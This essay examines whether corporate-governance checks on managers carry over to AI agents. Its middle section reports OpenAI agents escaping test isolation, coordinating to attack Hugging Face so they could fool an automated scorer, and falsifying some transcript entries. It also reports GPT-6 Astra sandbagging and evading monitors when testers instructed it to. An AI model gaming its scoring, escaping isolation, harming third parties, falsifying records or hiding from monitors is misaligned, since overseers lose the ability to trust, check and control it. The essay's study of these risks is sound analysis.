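In 82 percent of the cases with a named whistleblower, the employee reported having to leave or losing responsibilities for speaking up. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to speak up. In health care, where the government is a large customer, an employee who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered, usually between 15 and 30 percent. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the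 reward may not explain the whole gap.

Replacing staff with AI agents would remove both the reward and the fear of dismissal. It would also remove the variety of people who might speak up. Suppose 20 employees know about a fraud and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent.

If 20 copies of one AI model do the same jobs and all make the same decision, the chance is only 5 percent. The true gap is probably smaller, because real employees influence one another and copies that see different documents may decide differently.

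The same uniformity could help expose fraud. If a developer trained the model to report fraud 95 percent of the time, every company that used it would have a better whistleblower than most companies have now. It would need someone trustworthy to report to and would have to avoid accusing innocent people. Managers choosing an AI system might also prefer one that doesn't report fraud.

### The rules nobody writes down

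No contract covers everything an employer wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. Its designer trained it in an empty room, and when someone puts a vase in its path, it knocks the vase over. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if her contract did not mention it.

A worker avoids breaking a vase because her real contract contains more than its written terms. If she broke it, her employer might charge her for it or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she might feel ashamed. Courts and social norms fill the gaps in what the two sides wrote down. The duty of loyalty fills these gaps for managers. It can replace thousands of specific prohibitions because managers and judges have roughly the same idea of what disloyalty is.

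Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it would be impossible to write all these norms into a machine, because they depend so much on circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred. They propose instead that designers build AI that can predict which actions a community would condemn and assign a penalty to those actions. Fines and lost friendships seem hard to transfer to a machine, but guilt has a more natural equivalent, since a designer could make a system treat predicted disapproval as a loss.

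Developers have since trained language models on vast amounts of human writing, and these models can usually identify breaking a vase as wrong. This is a good deal of progress on predicting what people would condemn, but it doesn't show whether the predictions change what an agent does.

### Could AI agents be easier to govern than managers?

Managers cause agency costs because they want things for themselves. An agent that wants no office, salary, fame or leisure gains nothing from wasting the company's money, so *b*, the private gain per dollar in the earlier account of waste, is zero. It wouldn't waste a dollar even if it owned no shares, so the company wouldn't need to pay it in shares. On this view, incentive pay fails on AI agents because they lack the self-interest it is meant to counter.

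Owners can also test an AI agent in ways that no candidate for chief executive would accept. They can give it thousands of chances to steal in realistic simulations. If it steals in none of 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that it would steal in fewer than one case in 1,000, and the result applies to every identical copy. Kolt notes that researchers can even build deliberately deceptive agents to study them.

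An AI agent can record everything it does. Many agents also write out their reasoning step by step before they act, and developers can read that reasoning. A board sees only the minutes of a manager's meetings and whatever the manager chooses to say in them.

Dismissing an AI agent could be easy and cost almost nothing. It has no severance pay, lawyer or friends on the board, and the directors Jensen considered too polite would not have to worry about offending it. Its owners could also retrain it or restore an earlier version that behaved well, whereas a board can't find when a chief executive became dishonest and reverse the change. The Decoder reports that after the July attack on Hugging Face, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called for independent investigators to examine whether they could trace such misconduct to particular training runs.

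Owners could also stop many agents at once, whereas shareholders could hardly suspend all of a company's managers for a month. In 2026, OpenAI kept a significant number of workloads involving its newest models paused until they met stricter security requirements. But OpenAI was pausing its own research and testing, and a pause would be much more disruptive for a hospital or an electricity grid that relied on AI agents.

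This argument is strong, and it may well be right for AI agents that do limited tasks under close supervision. It depends on the agents having no goals that conflict with their instructions, behaving in tests as they do at work, and leaving records that people can understand. Even when test results are favourable, rare misconduct can add up across many copies of an agent. An agent that steals once in 1,000 opportunities, and has a million opportunities a day across all its copies, steals 1,000 times a day.

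### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that the agents could fool it.

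These agents were pursuing a passing score, not money, and went as far as attacking another company to get it, so an agent that doesn't want money can still have a *b* above zero. Some even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Economists usually assume an agent cares about his own reward, but a penalty on each agent's own score would have done little to stop agents that were willing to sacrifice that score.

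Knowing the norms did not restrain most of them either. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would be useful to the group, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused after concluding that the activity was malicious, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours joined in. A group of employees could also talk itself into something like this, but it would be remarkable if nine in ten did so within hours.

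The records were much better than investigators of a human conspiracy could expect. OpenAI gave METR's team about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and within six days on OpenAI's premises the team had worked out who had organised what. Enron's investigators had nothing comparable for Andrew Fastow. Still, METR's team needed roughly $400,000 of computing and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, all on a small scale as far as the team could see. The investigation was also limited to questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The records helped to explain the attack afterwards but did not prevent it.

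The July attack shows that isolation, one of the limits that should work on any agent, can fail if the agents are resourceful enough. It doesn't show how AI agents would behave in ordinary business, because OpenAI was testing their skill at breaking into software and the impossible tasks gave them an unusually strong reason to cheat. METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

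In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than the previous model, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to deliberately do badly in an evaluation, it could do so without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

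These results come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI reports that Astra otherwise behaved better than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. The model may therefore be both more trustworthy and harder to check, but monitors would also flag less misbehaviour if a model had become better at hiding it. OpenAI found the decline in how well Astra can be monitored through its own testing and published it, whereas few chief executives would publish such a finding about themselves. The company also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates other software.

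Whether people can read a model's reasoning depends partly on how developers build the model. Fortune (2026) reports that a new technique OpenAI had used in Astra alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. The securities laws solved a similar problem for company accounts by requiring every listed company to publish them, so that no company gained by withholding them from investors.

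### Not human, too many copies, or too capable

The table lists a verdict for each corrective and for each of the three undesigned supports. "Fails" means the corrective has no useful effect on an AI agent's conduct, even if it still works on the people around the agent.

| Corrective or support | What it needs | Verdict | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt and other limits on resources | An agent that cannot get round the limit | Carries over | Superior ability |
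| General rules set by large investors | Someone with the power to enforce them | Carries over | None specific to AI |
| Liability | Assets, liberty or a name to lose | Carries over if redesigned, to fall on developers and users | Not human |
| Disclosure | Records that others can read and trust | Carries over if redesigned, with tamper-proof logs and readable reasoning | Superior ability |
| Boards | Directors who understand what they approve | Carries over if redesigned, with better tools for checking | Superior ability |
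| Replacement after a takeover | Rivals who differ from the incumbents | Carries over if redesigned, with a choice of different models | Many copies |
| Fear of a takeover | A wish to keep the job that leads to better work | Fails | Not human |
| Pay in shares | A wish for money | Fails | Not human |
| Career and reputation | Future earnings to lose | Carries over if redesigned, through the developer's sales | Not human |
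| Staff who refuse or report | People who decide independently | Carries over if redesigned, with varied models trained to report | Many copies |
| Shared norms | An agent that knows them and gives them weight | Carries over if redesigned, through training | Not human |

The failures that come from agents not being human would occur even with a simple machine, since a fine doesn't deter a machine, however advanced it is. Because these failures don't depend on how capable the agent is, they are the most predictable. The law also has long experience of punishing people for what their companies, animals and equipment do. Penalizing the developer instead of the agent works as long as the developer can control the agent.

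Many copies of one model would cause trouble even if each were as human as any manager. If every large American company in 1980 had employed the same chief executive, no bidder could have offered shareholders anyone better, and every company would have made the same mistakes at once. Fama and Jensen recommended separating those who propose decisions from those who approve them, but this also achieves less if both are copies of one model. If one reviewer catches 90 percent of bad proposals, adding a second who independently catches 90 percent reduces the share that get through from 10 percent to 1 percent, while adding one who misses exactly the same proposals leaves it at 10 percent. Companies can reduce this problem by buying their agents and their monitors from different developers, though those models may still share some faults.

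Superior ability is the hardest of the three to design around. Most of the redesigned correctives require people to test an agent, read its records and understand its proposals. A more capable agent may be better at recognising tests and controlling what its records reveal, so people could lose these advantages when they rely on them most.

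## What happens when managers, boards and investors themselves use AI?

Managers, directors and investors already use AI, though people still hold nearly all of these positions. AI's effect on the correctives depends on whom it advises. A chief executive, as the agent, can use it to judge an acquisition. Directors or investors, on the principal's side, can use it to check what she has done. AI can also be the agent on both sides, with one system running a business and another supervising it.

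### When AI advises the chief executive

A chief executive who can't judge a deal has good reason to ask her directors for help, but they may conclude she isn't up to the job. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2026) study what happens when she can ask AI instead. They wrote the paper for the Financial Markets Group at the London School of Economics and call it the first formal analysis of how AI affects boards.

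The model covers two periods and has shareholders, a chief executive and a one-director board. The shareholders first choose the chief executive's bonus and how independent the board will be. She then decides whether to make the effort to find a deal. Nobody knows in advance how able she is or how hard the deal will be to judge, but once she finds one, she learns whether she can assess it herself. If she can't, she may ask the board. Before anyone knows how the deal turned out, the board decides whether to keep her for the second period.

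A chief executive who asks for help with a deal reveals that she could not assess it herself. On average, a newly hired chief executive can assess half of all deals, but one who has just failed to assess a deal will be able to assess only a third of later ones. A tough board will therefore replace her with a new hire, while a friendly board will keep her.

Ferreira and Li's diagrams use a numerical example, which is easier to follow in dollars. Suppose a successful deal earns $100 million and pays her a bonus of $4 million. Finding it costs her $2 million worth of effort, and apart from her pay, her job is worth $4.8 million to her in each period. With the board's help, a deal she can't assess succeeds 60 percent of the time. (It can fail because helping her distracts directors from routine compliance work.) If she says nothing, she gets no bonus but keeps her job. If she asks, she can expect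 a bonus of $2.4 million on average, so she will ask only if her chance of dismissal is 50 percent or less. In general, if *h* is the chance of success with the board's help, *w* her bonus, *B* the value of her job and π the chance that the board dismisses her for asking, she asks only if

π ≤ *hw*/*B*.

Shareholders would like to replace every manager who fails, but then no manager would admit to failing. In this example, they do best with a board that dismisses a failing manager half the time, accepting some entrenchment so that managers will admit failure.

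Ferreira and Li treat AI as both a "coworker", which solves some problems that its user could not, and a "tool", which makes the user better at solving problems herself.

Suppose AI, as a coworker, has a 20 percent chance of getting right a deal that she can't assess. This is much worse than the board's 60 percent, but nobody finds out that she needed help. If κ is AI's chance of success, the condition becomes

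π ≤ (*h* − κ)*w*/*B*.

At the old bonus, she would now ask the board for help only if her chance of dismissal were a third or less, so shareholders have to make the board friendlier. With her job safer, a smaller bonus of $3.3 million is enough to get her to look for deals. But a smaller bonus also gives her less reason to ask for help, so the board has to become friendlier still, which brings her chance of dismissal down to 28 percent.

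In the model, chief executives could take their problems to AI instead of the board, so shareholders make the board lenient enough that chief executives still bring it every problem. Weak chief executives therefore stay longer. Shareholders lose from this, even though no chief executive actually turns to AI instead of the board. Chief executives gain nothing overall, because lower pay exactly offsets their greater job security.

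Now suppose AI is also a tool that makes her 50 percent better, so that she can assess two-thirds of deals by herself. Shareholders can cut her bonus further because her effort succeeds more often, and the chance of dismissal after asking for help falls to 23 percent. But Ferreira and Li's formulas give shareholders an expected profit of $170 million over the two periods, compared with $156.5 million without AI and $156.3 million with AI only as a coworker. In this example, shareholders lose far less from weaker monitoring than they gain from better decisions. Ferreira and Li chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so the true sizes could be quite different.

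### Which assumptions matter?

Directors can learn about a manager's ability from her requests for advice, but this assumes that the board gives better advice than AI. If AI became the better adviser, she would have no reason to ask the board. AI has improved so quickly that the assumption may not hold for long.

She must also be able to consult AI secretly. If directors could read her exchanges with it, asking AI would expose her as much as asking the directors. A company can log what she does on its own systems, but not on her private phone.

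Another assumption is that the company can't promise her so much severance pay that she wouldn't mind being dismissed. Ferreira and Li say allowing limited severance would not change the general result, and American tax law penalises very large payments.

Shareholders choose how independent the board is, though in practice stock exchange rules limit that choice. If a board stayed as tough as it was before AI, some chief executives would hide their problems from it, and directors would know less about the company than they used to.

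Nobody has yet tested whether boards are changing in this way. A survey that Ferreira and Li cite found that top executives' use of AI grew by more than 50 percent in 2025, and that chief executives used it more than other executives did. This growth is too recent for any effect on dismissals to be clear.

### When AI advises directors and investors

Directors can use AI too, which makes their advice more valuable and gives the chief executive more reason to ask for it. Suppose AI raises the board's success rate from 60 to 80 percent, and the chief executive still has an AI coworker that succeeds 20 percent of the time. The chance of dismissal then rises from 28 to 42 percent. To bring it back to the original 50 percent, the board would have to succeed 92 percent of the time. Ferreira doubts that directors will gain so much more from AI than chief executives. He points out in an article for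 ECGI, a corporate governance research network, that chief executives use AI every day, whereas most independent directors work part-time.

The model also implies that using AI to help directors discover failed deals makes no difference, because the chief executive already tells them about every one. This is hard to believe of real boards. In the model, the board treats a chief executive caught hiding a problem no more harshly than one who admits it. Real directors probably would be harsher, and a greater chance of being caught would then encourage her to be honest.

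Several legal scholars are more hopeful about AI as a check on managers. Kamalnath's *The Perennial Quest for Board Independence* (2020) proposes using AI to make boards more independent. Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) goes further and suggests giving AI systems a minority of board seats. According to Heminway's *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026), Li hopes this would reduce agency costs, doubts about directors' independence and differences in the quality of boards.

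Some boards already use AI to challenge managers. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a director at a company that often buys others, who asks AI to argue against every deal. This could have helped at the companies Jensen studied, where directors were too polite to object. But executives also rehearse difficult boardroom discussions with AI replicas of their colleagues, so both sides may be better prepared.

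AI could help investors even more. The index fund manager in the earlier example would not spend $50,000 studying a company, because he stood to gain only $40,000 from improving it. If AI cut that cost to $5,000, the research would be worthwhile even with only a one-in-four chance of leading to the improvement. He would still have to persuade the company to act, and AI does much less to reduce the cost of a proxy contest.

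In January 2026 a large American financial institution announced that an internal AI system would guide its share votes in place of outside proxy advisers, according to News Anyway's *The AI CEO* (2026). The article doesn't name the institution, but the description matches JPMorgan's asset management arm. A single adviser's mistake would affect fewer votes if each investor used a different system, but investors who all used the same model could end up voting alike again. Companies would also have a reason to write their reports to suit the AI, as many adjusted their pay plans to suit proxy advisers.

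The main objection to using AI as a check is that directors may be unable to tell whether its answers are right. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that relying too heavily on a tool few directors fully understand could create a new kind of groupthink. Michael Siebecker, a law professor, argues in *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that if nobody can follow how a system reached its answer, shareholders can't judge whether the directors who relied on it acted responsibly.

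AI can also make a weak manager look capable. Ferreira and Li cite a 2024 study by Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, in which generative AI reduced evaluators' accuracy in screening applicants by 4 to 9 percent because less qualified people used it to write like experts. Directors may have the same difficulty judging a chief executive from a well-written proposal.

### Can an AI system be a director?

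An AI system can't be a director of a Delaware corporation, because the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires that every director "shall be a natural person". German law has a similar rule for a company's management board. British law requires only one director to be a natural person, so one company can serve as a director of another, but an AI system can't because it isn't a legal person.

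The rules for executives are less uniform. Nevada's statute explicitly requires officers to be human, Delaware's does not, and California's definition of "person" may allow an AI president, according to the National Law Review.

Directors may use AI as an adviser, but it is less clear how far the law protects them if the advice is bad. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, its officers and employees, or another person with expert knowledge whom the company chose with reasonable care. An AI system is not obviously any of these, and *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) examines whether the protection should apply. A lawyer quoted in *AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026) says that directors in South Africa who adopt an AI system's output as their own decision risk losing the protection of the business judgment rule.

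Daeenabi (2025) argues in *Beyond Human Oversight* that the requirement for directors to be human is outdated and that companies should be free to choose whether to have human or AI directors. Li would keep a minimum number of human directors, set term limits for AI directors and let shareholders sue them. But as with other AI agents, the threat of a lawsuit would work only if the developer or supplier had to pay. Heminway praises Li's article but is not persuaded to suggest an AI director to the boards she serves on.

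Cases of AI on company boards are rare, and some are partly publicity. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. Fergana News reports that VITAL could vote on investments, but Business Law Today says it was not a voting member. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi has a non-voting AI observer on its board. In April 2026 the British bank Lloyds acknowledged using an AI agent to help its directors and executives prepare for meetings. News Anyway found no Fortune 500 company that had given AI a vote on its board, though Freebairn says he knows of a few boards elsewhere that have.

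The best-documented AI director with a vote is SKAI, which Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented in October 2025. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) says that SKAI analyses the fund's rules and board decisions going back to 2008. The fund's chief executive says that SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. But Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, and that SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

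SKAI joined as one of seven board members, so it could not decide much alone. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would write its instructions and that the public would never see them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants independent AI directors. An AI director has no friendship with the chief executive and needs no fees, but its vote may depend on who chose it, instructed it and supplied its documents. If managers do all three, they choose their own supervisors, as they did through the proxy committees that Means described.

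When the head of Diligent told one chief executive about the company's AI product for boards, the chief executive said he would immediately replace a couple of his directors with it. He asked to pay half of what those directors cost, and said he wanted to make them nervous.

### When AI runs the business and supervises it

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, an experiment it called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, did the physical work. The shop lost money in the first trial, which lasted about a month. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

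Anthropic then used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and added a second AI agent as its chief executive. The shop mostly made a profit after that, and discounts fell by about 80 percent. But the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic thought the business might have become profitable despite it. Both agents were versions of Claude, so the chief executive may have been generous for the same reasons as the shopkeeper.

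The system did worse when the *Wall Street Journal* tried it in its newsroom late that year. Journalists talked it into giving away most of its stock, including a games console, and it lost more than $1,000. One journalist forged documents in which the company's board appeared to suspend the AI chief executive's powers, and both agents eventually accepted them.

These trials were small, many of the customers were trying to trick the agents, and AI has become far more capable since 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how much money an AI agent could make now. But they do show a kind of agency cost that Jensen and Meckling did not consider. The agents gained nothing from giving goods away, yet the owner lost money because the agents were too eager to please customers and could not tell who had the right to give them orders.

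Delaware may soon let AI agents run companies with no human managers. Its Secretary of State and the head of Norm Ai, a company that turns laws into instructions for AI systems, announced the plan in July 2026. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, call the new form an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AI agent would manage each AIC, which would also have a "member", similar to a shareholder, that could be a person or another company. The AIC could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name.

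The legislature could consider the bill in January 2027. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) explains that the scheme would begin as a 30-month experiment and a committee of state officials would decide which AICs could take part. Each would need a minimum amount of capital and would have to tell its business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous company. The agent would also have to log its activities, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*.

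The member would not be liable for the AIC's debts unless the member left the AIC with too little capital or used it to commit fraud or break the law. Suppose a member puts in $1 million, and the agent chooses a plan with a 90 percent chance of earning $3 million and a 10 percent chance of doing $50 million of harm. On average the plan loses $2.3 million. But the member can lose only its $1 million, so it gains $2.6 million on average, and the victims bear most of the harm.

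Ordinary limited liability creates the same temptation, but an ordinary company has human managers whom victims can sometimes sue and prosecutors can charge. An AIC might have no such person. Supporters argue in *Fortune* that giving AI a legal form creates a clear target for damages, but this helps only if the target can pay them. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor, expects an "overly generous liability shield". The amount of capital and any insurance that the state requires will therefore matter a great deal.

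### Which correctives become stronger or weaker?

The table compares the three arrangements, with human managers in the first two columns and AI managers in the last. The verdicts are judgements, not measured results.

| Corrective | AI advises managers | AI advises directors and investors | AI is the agent on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards | Weaker, because managers need directors' advice less | Stronger, if directors can judge its answers | Weaker, if both systems make the same mistakes |
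| Disclosure | Weaker, if managers use it to make reports look better | Stronger, because more people can afford to study reports | Better records, but people may struggle to follow them |
| Investors' votes | Little change | Stronger, because research costs less | Weaker, if investors and managers use the same model |
| Takeovers | Little change | Slightly stronger, because bidders can find badly run companies more easily | Weaker, if the bidder would use the same system |
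| Pay in shares | Smaller bonuses may be enough, but give managers less reason to ask for help | Little change | No effect on the AI manager |
| Personal liability | Little change, because managers still answer for their decisions | Uncertain, because the law on relying on AI is unclear | Weaker, because fewer people are responsible |

A company can have some of the problems in the last column without appointing AI to any office. If a chief executive has an AI model write the case for an acquisition, and her directors ask the same model to look for flaws, the review may miss whatever the proposal missed, even though people propose and approve the deal. Heminway notes that directors already rely on public AI tools for parts of their decisions, and asks how different this is from the AI directors Li has in mind.
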